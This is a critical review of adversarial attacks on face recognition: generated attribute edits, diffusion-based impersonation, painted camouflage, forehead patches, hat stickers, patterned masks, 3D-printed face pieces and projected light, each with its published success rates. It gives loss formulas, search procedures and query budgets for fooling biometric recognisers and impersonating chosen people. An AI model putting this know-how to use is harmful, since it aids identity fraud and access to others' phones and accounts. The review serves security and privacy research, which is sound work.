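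The method first uses a generator called StarGAN to make one edited version of the photograph for each of 40 attributes. It then scores how closely each version matches the original. The lower the score, the more that attribute matters. In an invented example, if blond hair gives a score of 0.95 and glasses give 0.70, the attack uses glasses.

This ranking shows which change moves the face furthest from the original, as dodging requires. Impersonation requires moving the face towards a particular target, which the ranking doesn't measure. For impersonation, the attack therefore also adjusts how it mixes two sets of the generator's internal features until the embedding approaches the target's.

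With full access to the recogniser, the attack succeeded almost every time in a test with 5,000 original faces and 5,000 targets. A visible change to one attribute seems very unlikely to make so many faces resemble so many unrelated targets. The adjusted mixture probably also leaves fine computed detail in the image, much like adversarial noise. If so, the attack is partly a generated edit and partly adversarial noise, and the visible change may explain only some of its success.

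The transfer results are more informative. Khedr and colleagues computed edits on either FaceNet or ArcFace and tested them on nine other recognisers, at a threshold that allowed one false match per thousand. The table shows the average of the nine impersonation rates they published for each method. MI-FGSM computes adversarial noise in many steps.

| Method | Computed on FaceNet | Computed on ArcFace |
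|---|---|---|
| Most significant attribute | 42.6% | 58.4% |
| SemanticAdv | 23.1% | 37.6% |
| Random attributes | 23.1% | 37.3% |
| Adversarial noise (MI-FGSM) | 25.2% | 50.8% |

SemanticAdv did no better on average than edits to random attributes, which supports the view that the choice of attribute matters. Edits computed on FaceNet had a large advantage over noise, while those computed on ArcFace had a fairly small one.

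The abstract gives the new attack a success rate of 80.5%, 35.5 percentage points above existing methods. This is its best result across 18 combinations, and comes from transferring the attack from ArcFace to a recogniser with a similar architecture. The 35.5-point gap is with SemanticAdv, while noise reached 69.7% in the same test. The new attack's lowest result was 27.6%.

Changing two significant attributes instead of one slightly lowered the average, although it changed the picture more. Changing more than two made some faces look unrealistic. The 40 attributes also include sex and apparent age. As with warped faces, a recogniser that no longer identifies the original person after such an edit may not be making an error. Khedr and colleagues did not ask people whom they saw in the pictures.

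### A diffusion model aimed at one target

Recent attacks use diffusion models, which can produce much more convincing pictures. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, usually guided by a text description. If someone adds a moderate amount of noise to a photograph, the model can restore a similar photograph with some of the details redrawn. *Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, preprint, June 2026) uses this process in Stable Diffusion 2.1, a freely available image generator, to edit a source person's face until recognisers match it to a target.

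The attack leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters for each pair of source and target to steer the restoration. A mask restricts the edit to the face and prioritizes the landmarks and the pixels that most affect the match with the target. The attack then blends the new face into the original photograph so that the background and lighting still fit.

The training lowers a weighted sum of five terms. The most important for impersonation is

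$$L_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\bigl(0,\; \tau_k + \Delta - s_k\bigr)$$

where *s*ₖ is the match score between the edited face and the target on recogniser *k*, *τ*ₖ is that recogniser's threshold and Δ is a safety margin. With a threshold of 0.4 and a margin of 0.1, a score of 0.3 adds a penalty of 0.2, and any score of 0.5 or more adds none. The attack thus has no reason to make the face resemble the target more than it needs to. Averaging over several recognisers favours changes that work on all of them, which makes transfer more likely.

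Another term compares the direction the embedding has moved with the direction from source to target. A third penalises any remaining similarity to the source above a set level. The fourth checks that the model still removes noise properly inside the mask, which keeps the picture realistic.

The fifth term pushes the edited face to agree with a short description of the target's face, which a second model writes and which mentions such things as the shape of the nose or the colour of the eyes. In a test on one recogniser, removing this term lowered the success rate only from 91.0% to 87.8%, while removing the term that suppresses the source lowered it to 84.6%. The name "text-guided" therefore overstates the role of the text, because the match scores guide most of the edit.

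### Success rates and the choice of threshold

Ahmadieh and Karimian took 1,000 source photographs from each of two public collections, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ. For each test, they optimised the edits on three of four recognisers and measured success on the fourth, which makes the test black-box. An edit counted as a success if the edited photograph's similarity score with the target exceeded a threshold set for a 1% false match rate.

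The table lists FFHQ results first, then CelebA-HQ results. CLIP2Protect is a 2023 privacy tool that applies makeup based on a text description. DiffAIM is a recent method that also uses diffusion.

| Recogniser | Unedited | CLIP2Protect | DiffAIM | Adv-TGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 3.2% / 2.1% | 50.6% / 46.2% | 82.2% / 80.6% | 88.8% / 90.6% |
| IRSE50 | 2.2% / 5.6% | 83.9% / 78.5% | 91.0% / 90.4% | 94.6% / 94.8% |
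| MobileFace | 4.9% / 13.6% | 74.0% / 71.4% | 94.2% / 93.1% | 95.4% / 96.2% |
| FaceNet | 2.1% / 0.8% | 43.7% / 41.3% | 68.2% / 64.1% | 63.4% / 63.4% |

Adv-TGD had an average success rate of 85.90%, compared with 82.85% for DiffAIM and 61.20% for CLIP2Protect. On FaceNet, it succeeded less often than DiffAIM and far less often than it did on the other recognisers, so an attacker who does not know which recogniser a system uses cannot rely on achieving the average rate.

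The test was lenient, as the column for unedited photographs shows. If the false match rate had really been 1%, about 1% of these strangers would have matched the target. The actual average was 4.31%, and MobileFace accepted 13.6% on CelebA-HQ. One possible reason is that each collection had only five targets, each paired with 200 source photographs. If a recogniser gives one target high similarity scores with many people, that affects a fifth of the collection's results.

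Even if the 1% rate were accurate, it would be far more lenient than the rate NIST sets for border photographs. The attack stops altering the face once the score clears the threshold by a small margin, so many of the edits would probably fail at a stricter threshold. An attacker who knew this could aim for a larger margin, but the change would presumably be more visible, and the published tests do not show by how much.

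Ahmadieh and Karimian also submitted 100 pairs from each collection to Face++, the commercial service that Sharif and colleagues had attacked with digital glasses. They report distributions of the similarity scores it returned, but no success rate at an operating threshold. The attack also worked with other image generators, with success rates of 87.5% using an older version of Stable Diffusion and 83.5% using FLUX.1.

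### Three measures of image quality

Ahmadieh and Karimian describe the edited faces as photorealistic and support this with three standard measures. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, compares the edited image with the original pixel by pixel:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the average squared difference between the pixel values. Adv-TGD's PSNR of 28.18 decibels corresponds to a typical difference of about 10 levels on a 0-to-255 scale. TIP-IM, an attack that uses adversarial noise, reached 33.21 decibels, or about 6 levels.

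Structural similarity (SSIM) compares patterns of brightness and contrast in small areas of two images, and equals 1 if the images are identical. Adv-TGD had the highest SSIM of the methods compared, at 0.981. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the general statistics of a set of edited images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. Adv-TGD had an FID of 25.90, and two other methods had lower ones, the lowest being 22.58.

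PSNR and SSIM measure the whole picture, including the background, which the attack barely changes. If the face filled a third of the picture and nothing else changed, a typical difference of 10 levels across the whole picture would mean about 17 levels within the face. That is ten times the average change in the first digital attack by Sharif and colleagues. However, smooth changes to facial features can be less noticeable than noise of the same size.

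None of the three measures shows whom the face looks like. Ahmadieh and Karimian write that the source face gradually takes on the target's features during the optimisation, including the jawline, eye shape and skin texture. The recognisers may therefore be partly detecting a resemblance that people would also see. A test with human viewers could distinguish faces that only a recogniser confuses with the target from faces that have become a mixture of the two people.

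### Stripes and chevrons

The privacy tools discussed so far work only on image files, so they don't help someone whom a stranger photographs in the street. *Adversarial Camouflage*, published in March 2026 by researchers at the University of Luxembourg, returns to face paint. Unlike CV dazzle, it uses a pattern chosen by a computer and meant to make recognisers fail after they have found the face.

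The pattern consists of stripes or chevrons (V-shaped bands). The optimiser adjusts only their colours, width and angle to lower the match scores between photographs of the same person as far as possible, across many people. This involves only a handful of values, compared with thousands for a pair of printed glasses. Everyone can use the same finished pattern, and an amateur can paint it.

Painting hundreds of faces would have taken too long, so the researchers first had an image generator add the patterns to existing photographs. They then painted three patterns on 20 volunteers of varied ethnic backgrounds, took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances, and tested ten recognisers. In the table, accuracy is how often the recognisers correctly judged that two photographs showed the same person.

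| Pattern | Generated test images, average | Painted faces, average | Painted faces, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99.5% | 98.6% to 100% |
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% | 90.0% to 99.0% |
| Best chevrons, any colours | 26.2% | 80.2% | 48.7% to 97.2% |
| Best stripes, restricted colours | 69.3% | 82.8% | 62.1% to 96.8% |

The optimised patterns also worked better than the random one on real faces, so the optimisation had an effect, but it was much smaller than the generated images suggested. The chevrons caused about three in four comparisons to fail on the generated images, and one in five on painted skin.

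The effect also depended heavily on the recogniser. Two versions of FaceNet failed about half the time with the chevrons, while four of the ten recognisers still had an accuracy above 94%. Match scores fell on nearly all of them, but often not far enough to drop below the threshold for a match. The photographs were sharp and well lit, which made recognition easy to begin with.

Discreet makeup nearly eliminated recognition in the corridor, while bold stripes had much less effect in the Luxembourg experiment. The two experiments differ too much to show that discreet makeup is the better disguise. Guetta and colleagues designed the discreet makeup for each face, whereas the stripes were the same for everyone. Wang and colleagues note that patterns meant to work for many people are harder to optimise and succeed less often. The corridor system also missed more than half of the frames even without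 makeup, while the Luxembourg system recognised nearly every unpainted face.

Several volunteers reported that they could not unlock their phones while their faces were painted. The researchers suggest that phones use a strict threshold, but they did not count the failures or test the phones systematically. Phones with Face ID also measure depth with infrared light, so their behaviour is weak evidence about recognisers that use ordinary photographs.

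The paper's ethics statement presents the method as a way for people to protect their privacy at lawful protests and at civil and military parades, and acknowledges that someone could use it to break the law. It argues that a criminal would do better to cover the face, and claims only that the paint makes mass surveillance harder. The Luxembourg Army funded the work, and the researchers also see possible military uses.

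### Photographs edited for privacy

People have good reasons to want protection from face search. Companies have gathered photographs from the web and made them searchable without asking the people in them, so someone who once posted a holiday picture may become identifiable to any of these companies' customers.

The best-known tool against this is Fawkes, a free program that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2020. They said they built it because photographs were being collected without consent. By May 2022, it had been downloaded more than 840,000 times. Fawkes makes small computed changes to a photograph before its owner posts it. If a company then trains its recogniser on the altered photographs, the recogniser learns a false description of the owner's face and should fail to match it to an unaltered photograph taken later.

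Fawkes adds adversarial noise to protect a face from recognition, while CLIP2Protect aims to do so with a visible edit. CLIP2Protect searches inside a generative model for a version of the face that has the makeup the user described and also misleads recognisers. The result can look like a normal portrait of someone wearing lipstick.

Makeup suits some users better than others. Khedr and colleagues report that AMT-GAN, another tool that transfers makeup, produces good images mainly of women, because its training data contained too few men. Ahmadieh and Karimian criticise makeup-based tools in general for demographic bias in their training data. The edit may also draw unwanted attention to a man who does not normally wear makeup.

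### Whose identity the photograph takes on

To protect privacy, an edit only has to stop a photograph from matching the person in it, but researchers often score protective edits by how often the photograph matches somebody else. The 61.20% for CLIP2Protect is the share of protected photographs that recognisers matched to a chosen target. Ahmadieh and Karimian introduce their attack by raising concerns about surveillance and identity theft, but they likewise measure how often it produces a match with one of ten other people.

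Those targets are real people, whose pictures come from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs, and FFHQ, a set of portraits that people had uploaded to the photo site Flickr. If a police force or a private company had one of them in its gallery and searched with an edited photograph, the target could appear at the top of the results. Someone who used the tool only to stay private would then have directed an investigation at an uninvolved person who had not agreed to be a target. Ahmadieh and Karimian call for biometric systems that can withstand such attacks, but do not discuss this risk to the target.

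Researchers have understandable reasons for using a target face. Impersonation is harder than dodging, so it makes a demanding test. A fixed target also gives the optimiser a clear direction, whereas moving away from the owner's identity could produce almost any face, including unnatural ones. These reasons apply to experiments, and they do not require a public tool to use a living person's face.

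Impersonation doesn't guarantee privacy, because an edited photograph can match the target and still match its owner. Suppose the embeddings of the owner and the target are at right angles. An edited photograph halfway between them is 45 degrees from each, so its cosine similarity to both is about 0.71, and it matches both at a threshold of 0.4. Adv-TGD includes a term to discourage this, but its published success rate measures only matches with the target. A user would also need to know how many edited photographs no longer match their owner.

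A tool could edit a face to match one that belongs to nobody, such as one made by an image generator. This would target no real person, but a large gallery may well contain people who resemble the invented face. Simple dodging also has no intended victim, but a ranked search will still return innocent people as candidates.

Using one target face for many people also makes their photographs more similar to one another, because every edit moves its photograph towards the same place in the embedding space. Two hundred people who all used the same target could start to match each other. Giving each user a different invented face would reduce this similarity. If all of a user's photographs were edited towards the same invented face, a company could link them under a false identity.

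### Protection against recognisers that do not exist yet

A person edits a photograph once, to fool the face recognisers available at the time. A company that copies the photograph can keep it and run it through every recogniser it later buys or trains. The protection has to work against all of them, and the owner cannot improve it after sharing the photograph.

The company can also run a tool such as Fawkes on photographs of people it already knows, then train a new recogniser to match the edited versions with the originals. Similar training roughly halved the errors caused by sunglasses in tests by Tian and colleagues, and it made the recognisers of Dabouei and colleagues much more resistant to noise, though less so to warps. A free tool is especially vulnerable because the company can download it too. Fawkes also loses much of its effect if the company has unaltered photographs of the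 same person, and many people had years of them online before the tool appeared.

Paint worn in public has the same weakness, since surveillance footage can be kept as long as a posted photograph. Someone who walks past a camera unrecognised today may be recognised when the operator searches the old footage with better software. In the Luxembourg tests, FaceNet failed to recognise about half of the faces painted with chevrons, but the transformers, a newer type of network, each recognised more than 90% of them.

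Temporary protection can still be useful. A recording may be deleted before a better recogniser is available, and many searches matter only on the day, such as a live scan of a demonstration. But a user who posts an edited portrait may expect it to stay anonymous permanently, and none of these experiments tested that.

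## Patches, masks and projected light tested on unfamiliar systems

Sharif and colleagues tested most of their eyeglass frames on the recognisers they had designed the frames to fool. Later researchers have tried stickers, masks and projected light on recognisers they had not used to design the attacks, including a few commercial products.

### Why attacks transfer, and why they often fail

Face recognisers are trained for the same job on similar photographs. To tell people apart, each has to rely on features that vary between people but change little in one person, such as the shape of the eyebrows. Hiding or replacing such a feature should lower the match score on most recognisers. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) discuss transfer, in which an attack made for one network also works on another. They attribute it to weaknesses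 that networks share and to similar decision boundaries, the dividing lines between one answer and another. They add that researchers still disagree about why adversarial changes mislead networks at all.

Each network also learns some features of its own, which depend on its architecture, its training photographs and the random values it started from. An optimiser that works with only one recogniser cannot separate these from the shared features, so it uses any that lower the score.

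Suppose someone's photograph scores 0.64 on two recognisers, both with a threshold of 0.4 (all figures here are invented). A patch computed on the first recogniser lowers its score by 0.60, of which 0.20 comes from features that both recognisers use and 0.40 from peculiarities of the first. The first recogniser's score falls to 0.04, far below the threshold, so it no longer recognises the person. Only the shared 0.20 carries over to the second, which still recognises the person with a score of 0.44.

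A patch can work far better on the recogniser it was computed on than on a similar one. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, computed patches in the shape of eyeglass frames on a CosFace recogniser. With one standard method, the patches dodged CosFace in all 400 pairs of photographs, but dodged ArcFace, a recogniser trained in a similar way, in only one.

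A weak recogniser may fail whenever anything covers the forehead, so a high success rate on a second recogniser doesn't prove that an attack transfers. The experiment also has to test a plain patch for comparison.

### A forehead patch found by trial and error

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, published in September 2025, includes such a comparison. Its attack, GaP (Gaussian Patch), is a grey, symmetrical pattern worn on the forehead. The pattern is made of Gaussian blobs, which are oval spots that fade towards the edge.

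The search for the pattern needs only match scores, not gradients. It starts with a blank patch, tries a batch of random blobs, keeps whichever one lowers the scores most, and then tries another batch on top of it. This is a greedy search, since it always takes the best next step without planning ahead. From time to time it starts again from a blank patch, in case the earlier choices have led to a dead end. The quantity it tries to lower is

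$$L(P) = \sum_{x,y \in \{A,B\}} \text{score}\bigl(I_x \text{ with patch } P,\; I_y\bigr)$$

where *A* and *B* label two photographs of one person. The sum has four terms, because the search compares each patched photograph with both unpatched ones. The researchers call the patch universal, meaning that one pattern works for everybody. But the published procedure uses photographs of a single person, and it is unclear whether all the people in the tests had the same pattern.

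The paper also gives two figures for the number of queries: about 10,000 in the abstract and about 20,000 in the description of the method. Rate limits on a commercial service would delay an attack of either size. Microsoft's free tier allowed 20 requests a minute, so 10,000 queries would take more than eight hours and 20,000 nearly 17. At the default paid rate of ten a second, 20,000 would take about half an hour. If a patch developed on one recogniser also works on another, an attacker can avoid these limits by running the search on their own recogniser.

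The researchers ran the search on ArcFace and then tested the patch on FaceNet and SphereFace. The table gives the share of photographs that no longer matched the same person, for two public photo collections. The controls were a rectangle and a piece of somebody else's forehead. The paper describes the rectangle as grey in one passage and as random noise in another.

| On the forehead | ArcFace, LFW | ArcFace, CelebA | FaceNet, LFW | FaceNet, CelebA | SphereFace, LFW |
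|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 2.3% | 2.4% | 15.9% | 23.8% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 6.0% | 68.2% | 64.3% | 58.1% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 69.0% | 86.4% | 86.9% | 98.9% |

Surprisingly, the patch did better on the two unfamiliar recognisers than on the one used to design it. The controls explain why, since FaceNet failed in about two thirds of cases even when the patch just showed another person's forehead, with no computed pattern. On the LFW photographs, GaP raised the failure rate by about 75 percentage points on ArcFace compared with the control, but by only 18 on FaceNet. The pattern does transfer, but much of its 86% success on FaceNet reflects how easily that recogniser fails.

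Ten people then wore the patch in front of a camera. Each walked towards it for a minute indoors and a minute outdoors, moving their head naturally by up to 15 degrees. The researchers added ten reference photographs of each person to the LFW and CelebA collections and counted the frames in which the system misidentified the wearer. This happened in 63% to 72% of frames with ArcFace, depending on the light and the collection, and in 92% to 99% with FaceNet.

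A frame apparently counted as misidentified when a stranger's photograph scored higher than the wearer's own, even if the stranger's score would not have passed a threshold. A larger collection contains more strangers whose photographs might score higher, and the rates were higher with CelebA, which has about 10,000 people, than with LFW, which has about 5,700. The researchers report no rates for the same walks without a patch or with a plain one, although these controls were very informative in the tests on image files.

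ArcFace still ranked the wearer first in roughly a third of frames. The corridor system in Guetta and colleagues' makeup experiment raised an alarm after seven recognised frames. A minute of video contains far more frames than that, so such a system might well have caught many of the wearers.

All these tests measure dodging, since the search never tries to produce a match with another person. The researchers acknowledge that people would notice the patch. They did not test it on commercial systems or on transformers, which were the most resistant to face paint in the Luxembourg tests.

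### A hat sticker and a patterned mask

An attacker can put a patch on a hat and leave the face uncovered. Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, stuck a printed rectangle to the front of a hat pulled down to the eyes. They designed it with full access to an ArcFace recogniser and allowed for how paper bends and tilts on a hat. They tested it on ten people aged 5 to 36. The baseline was a photograph of each person in the same hat without the sticker, so the hat alone can't account for the result. In most cases the sticker lowered the match score by more than 0.5, and only one person still scored above 0.2.

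Komkov and Petiushko give no success rate, because it would depend on the threshold. They put suitable thresholds for this recogniser between 0.328 and 0.823, depending on how many false matches an operator allows. Nine of the ten people scored below even the lowest of these. In further photographs of four people, the sticker worked best when the wearer leaned forward and became less effective as they raised their head and the camera captured less of the sticker.

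Komkov and Petiushko also tried the stickers on recognisers with different architectures, training methods and training photographs. The scores still fell, but by less. The researchers conclude only that the stickers made people "less recognizable", which is fair, since a smaller drop may leave the score above the threshold.

In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) printed a pattern on a fabric face mask and designed it to work for any wearer, unlike a hat sticker made for one person. They computed the pattern from 500 photographs of 100 people, using a three-dimensional reconstruction of each face to place the mask realistically. The attack could lower the average score over several recognisers at once, so a pattern tuned to only one network would reduce that average very little. The study used nine recognisers, trained with the ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace methods.

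In a test that imitated a surveillance camera, the system identified 1 of 30 people (3.34%) wearing the patterned mask, but at least 25 of 30 (83.34%) wearing any other mask tested. This comparison separates the effect of the pattern from the considerable effect of wearing a mask at all. On one ArcFace recogniser, a plain blue, black or white mask reduced the average match score from 0.73 to between 0.40 and 0.43. When the enrolled images included masked versions, the score with a plain mask was about 0.55. An operator could therefore make the attack harder by enrolling people both with and without masks. The pattern is meant to stop the system from recognising the wearer, so this is also a dodging attack.

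Both optimisers produced patterns that looked like part of a face, although neither was programmed to draw one. Komkov and Petiushko thought the stickers showed raised eyebrows, and suggested that the optimiser had drawn the most important facial feature in the only place available, above the real eyebrows. The mask pattern resembled a nose, mouth and chin so closely that Zolfi and colleagues added control masks showing the lower half of an ordinary man's and woman's face.

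### Patches made of facial features

Xiao and colleagues tested whether this resemblance helps an attack to transfer. They used StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic portrait of someone who doesn't exist. Their attack, GenAP, adjusts these numbers instead of the pixels and takes the patch from the resulting portrait. In the formula for physical attacks given earlier, it replaces the freely chosen patch *p* with the generated face *h(s)*:

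$$x' = (1 - M)\cdot x + M \cdot h(s)$$

Here *s* is the list of numbers and the mask *M* has the shape of eyeglass frames. To impersonate a target *t*, the attack minimizes the squared distance between the embeddings of *x′* and *t*. For dodging, it maximizes the squared distance between the embeddings of *x′* and another photograph of the wearer. The embeddings have length 1, so the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine score, and reducing the distance raises the score.

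The patch shows eyes, brows and skin whatever numbers the attack chooses. Xiao and colleagues compared these patches with noise-like ones that covered the same area and were made with established methods for improving transfer. The table shows success rates for patches computed on ArcFace and tested on image files from the CelebA-HQ collection. Aliyun is a commercial service from the Chinese company Alibaba.

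| Tested on | Dodging, noise-like | Dodging, face-like | Impersonation, noise-like | Impersonation, face-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace itself | 100% | 99.75% | 100% | 100% |
| CosFace | 29.75% | 61.00% | 36.75% | 58.25% |
| FaceNet | 70.50% | 93.75% | 27.25% | 46.25% |
| Aliyun | 73.50% | 99.00% | 6.50% | 17.00% |

In the white-box test, both kinds of patch fooled ArcFace nearly every time, but the face-like patches did much better on the unfamiliar recognisers.

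A generator restricts the search to smooth, natural-looking patterns, but that alone did not stop the attack from exploiting one network's peculiarities. The patches also had to contain facial features. Xiao and colleagues tested this with a version of StyleGAN2 trained on pictures of cars. Its patches impersonated the target on ArcFace in 98.5% of cases, but on CosFace and FaceNet in only about 10%.

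This suggests that recognisers respond alike mainly to the kind of picture they were all trained on. Training forces each of them to respond appropriately to the shape of a brow or the colour of an eye, but it doesn't determine how they respond to coloured speckles or a piece of car bodywork on a face, so each network responds differently to those.

The noise-like attack also transferred better when it started from the target's eye region instead of the attacker's. Its impersonation success on CosFace rose from 36.75% to 49.75%, reducing GenAP's lead to 8.5 percentage points. Allowing larger pixel changes improved transfer at first, but made it worse beyond about 40 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The larger range still included the patches that transferred better, but the optimiser did not find them because it kept improving the result on ArcFace.

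Similarly, GaP's success rate on FaceNet fell from 86.4% to 58.2% when the researchers allowed colour, even though a colour patch can show any grey pattern. Without the symmetry requirement, it fell to 68.5%. GaP's blobs do not come from pictures of faces, but they are smooth and symmetrical, as faces roughly are. A patch can therefore transfer without realistic features, at least to recognisers as easily disturbed as FaceNet and SphereFace.

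Pasting the target's eye region onto the attacker works less well than GenAP. When Xiao and colleagues tried it, the result passed as the target in 37% of cases on CosFace and 30% on FaceNet. GenAP probably does better because the patch has to compensate for the attacker's uncovered nose, mouth and jaw, and the features that do this best need not be the target's own.

Face-like patches did not transfer better than noise from every recogniser used to compute them. With patches computed on FaceNet, GenAP impersonated targets on ArcFace in 27.5% of cases, against 30% for noise that started from the target's face. On CosFace the rates were 24.5% and 33%. The comparison for dodging is also uncertain. According to the appendix, the noise-like dodging patches had no limit on pixel changes, but the main text gives a limit of 40 levels. If the appendix is right, the noise-like attack may have had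 a poor setting for transfer, and the reported gap in dodging probably overstates the advantage of face-like patches.

### Printed faces and projected light

Flat patches lose their effect when they bend or when the head turns. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) describes AT3D, an attack that uses a three-dimensional piece of face. It relies on a 3D morphable model, a statistical model built from scans of many people. In simplified form, the model describes any face as

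$$\text{face} = \text{average face} + \sum_i \alpha_i\, b_i$$

where each *bᵢ* is a typical way in which faces differ and *αᵢ* is the amount of it. As *Adversarial Camouflage* explains, AT3D changes these amounts instead of moving every point of the surface separately. The principle is the same as in GenAP, since the attack can choose only among shapes and colours that resemble a face.

The researchers photographed volunteers, computed a piece for each, 3D-printed it and stuck it to the volunteer's face. They tested 50 pairs of attacker and target on commercial recognition services. They report successful impersonation on two services, one mobile phone and one automated access-control system. AT3D is therefore one of the few attacks in which a worn object has led a commercial product to accept the wearer as a chosen other person. However, one phone and one access-control system are too few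 to show how often the attack would work on others. The researchers also sent altered images to commercial services that check for a live face, which is an easier test than standing before a camera that measures depth.

With projected light, an attacker does not need to print anything. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) describes a setup with an ordinary camera and projector, which the attacker calibrates once for a given place. The attacker can then change the pattern immediately to target different enrolled people, whereas the pattern on printed glasses is fixed. In 2025, Liu, Wei and colleagues presented ProjAttacker, which projects a computed three-dimensional mask onto the face to account for the face's shape.

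Unlike printed paper, a projector can brighten skin but not darken it. Suppose a face in a dim room reflects 100 units of light and the projector adds anything from 0 to 100. The brightest parts of the pattern are then twice as bright as the darkest. In daylight, where the face reflects 1,000 units, the same projector makes the brightest parts only 10% brighter than the darkest. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, name surrounding light as the main obstacle to optical attacks. *Adversarial Camouflage* raises the same objection to ProjAttacker and also criticizes its need for special equipment. A projector also has to stay pointed at the face, which is much easier at a door where people stand still than in a street.

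### Commercial services, cameras and phones

A single success rate for Aliyun would be misleading, because face-like patches made 99% of people unrecognisable to the service but let only 17% pass as their target. On the lower-quality LFW photographs, the figures were 98.5% and 10%. The pattern was the same for Face++, with 80% and 34% on CelebA-HQ. A strict threshold would produce this pattern, since it makes dodging easier and impersonation harder.

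On CosFace, in contrast, dodging succeeded 61% of the time and impersonation 58%. Xiao and colleagues had set the thresholds of the three research recognisers to give the highest accuracy on a set with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. At a stricter threshold, impersonation would succeed less often. In a search where the target had to rank first among 400 people, impersonation success on CosFace fell from 58% to 34%, while dodging rose from 61% to 71%.

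The Aliyun test used image files, so it did not involve a camera. In *From Pixels to Reality* (March 2026), Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues tested a commercial face-recognition camera whose internals they did not know. They computed patches on ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace together, then displayed them on a phone screen held near the mouth. Five volunteers took part, with five personal patches for each method and five attempts with each patch.

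The camera failed to give the right identity in 56% of cases with one version of the attack and 48% with the other. With three earlier attacks, including the pattern by Zolfi and colleagues, it failed in 24% to 28%. That pattern succeeded almost every time as a mask in its own experiment, but a phone screen shows it at the wrong size and shape, so the comparison favours the attack designed for a screen. Leonenkova and colleagues report that the camera still detected the person correctly when the screen was black, white or randomly patterned, but they give no figures.

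The version that penalised sharp colour changes was more successful. Leonenkova and colleagues nevertheless argue that a screen makes such smoothing unnecessary and that leaving it out improves transfer. Their own results are weak evidence to the contrary. All the published rates are multiples of 4%, as they would be if each of the 25 patches had counted once, and in that case the two versions differ by two patches.

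The test covered only dodging, which is more useful against surveillance than at a locked door. But the phone's screen has to face the camera, and people normally speak into a phone with the screen facing them.

Phones are a more tempting target for impersonation because a successful attack gives access to the owner's data. RealAI, a Chinese company where several of the GenAP researchers worked, claimed in 2021 that it had unlocked phones with printed glasses. The GenAP paper of the same year does not confirm this, because its physical test included no phone and no count of successful unlocks. In that test, one volunteer wore printed frames designed to impersonate three targets, and Xiao and colleagues measured match scores on CosFace and FaceNet. The average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.33 for face-like frames and were mostly lower for noise-like frames. Unlike these two recognisers, a phone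 may also check whether the face is live.

AT3D has since provided published evidence that a printed object can get past a phone, although the printed piece of face it uses is a much more elaborate disguise than a pair of glasses. In their 2024 survey, Wang and colleagues report that researchers have run such tests on phones including the iPhone 11, the Samsung Galaxy S10 and the Xiaomi Redmi K20 Pro, and on the payment app Alipay. All three phones came out in 2019. Manufacturers can replace the recogniser in a software update, so even a well-documented success on one of these phones would be weak evidence about the same model today, and weaker evidence about a new one.

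## Defences against noise tested on face-region attacks

The experiments with glasses, makeup, patches and masks used different recognisers, photographs and measures of success, so they do not show whether accessories are more dangerous than adversarial noise. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared the two on the same five recognisers and tested whether a defence that works against one kind of change also works against others.

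### Four dimensions of an attack

FACESEC varies an attack in four ways, starting with the kind of change. Noise could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, while accessories could have any colour within a fixed area. The accessories were eyeglass frames, a face mask, and stickers on the forehead and both cheeks. The stickers covered about 20% of the image. The mask had a grid of 16 by 8 coloured cells because coarse cloth cannot show fine detail.

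Attackers also differ in whether they know the recogniser's architecture, its training photographs, both or neither. Without full knowledge, an attacker trains a substitute network, designs the attack on it and relies on the attack transferring to the recogniser. The remaining differences between attacks are the goal, either dodging or impersonation, and the number of photographs that share one pattern.

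Tong and colleagues tested VGGFace, FaceNet and three ArcFace networks of different depths, mainly as closed-set classifiers for 100 people, with one test photograph per person. In other tests, they compared the networks' embeddings, using a threshold that allowed one false match per thousand comparisons. All the accessories were digital, so the results do not include the losses from printing and filming.

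### Noise compared with accessories

The table shows success rates against the closed-set classifiers, averaged over the five recognisers.

| Attack | Attacker knows neither | Training photographs only | Architecture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, noise | 75.6% | 78.8% | 91.4% | 97.8% |
| Dodging, glasses | 10.8% | 13.0% | 54.8% | 99.2% |
| Dodging, stickers | 2.2% | 2.6% | 39.6% | 97.4% |
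| Dodging, mask | 27.6% | 35.8% | 67.6% | 99.6% |
| Impersonation, noise | 15.8% | 21.8% | 58.2% | 96.6% |
| Impersonation, glasses | 0.8% | 0.8% | 8.4% | 81.6% |
| Impersonation, stickers | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 80.4% |
| Impersonation, mask | 0.6% | 0.8% | 7.2% | 81.8% |

When the attacker had full knowledge of the target system, every attack dodged recognition nearly every time. Attacks using accessories lost far more of their effectiveness than noise did when the attacker lacked full knowledge, and they almost never achieved impersonation. Tong and colleagues tried to improve transfer by designing attacks on several substitute networks at once and by carrying part of each step's direction into the next. These techniques raised the success rate of noise by up to 55 percentage points and of masks by up to 16, but hardly helped stickers.

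Knowing the architecture helped the attacker much more than knowing the training photographs. Dodging attacks with stickers succeeded against FaceNet 92% of the time when the attacker knew only the architecture, and 1% when the attacker knew only the photographs. However, Tong and colleagues built each classifier from a public, pretrained recogniser, so the attacker's substitute model, if it had the right architecture, apparently started from the same learned parameters as its target. That is a much bigger advantage than knowing the architecture alone.

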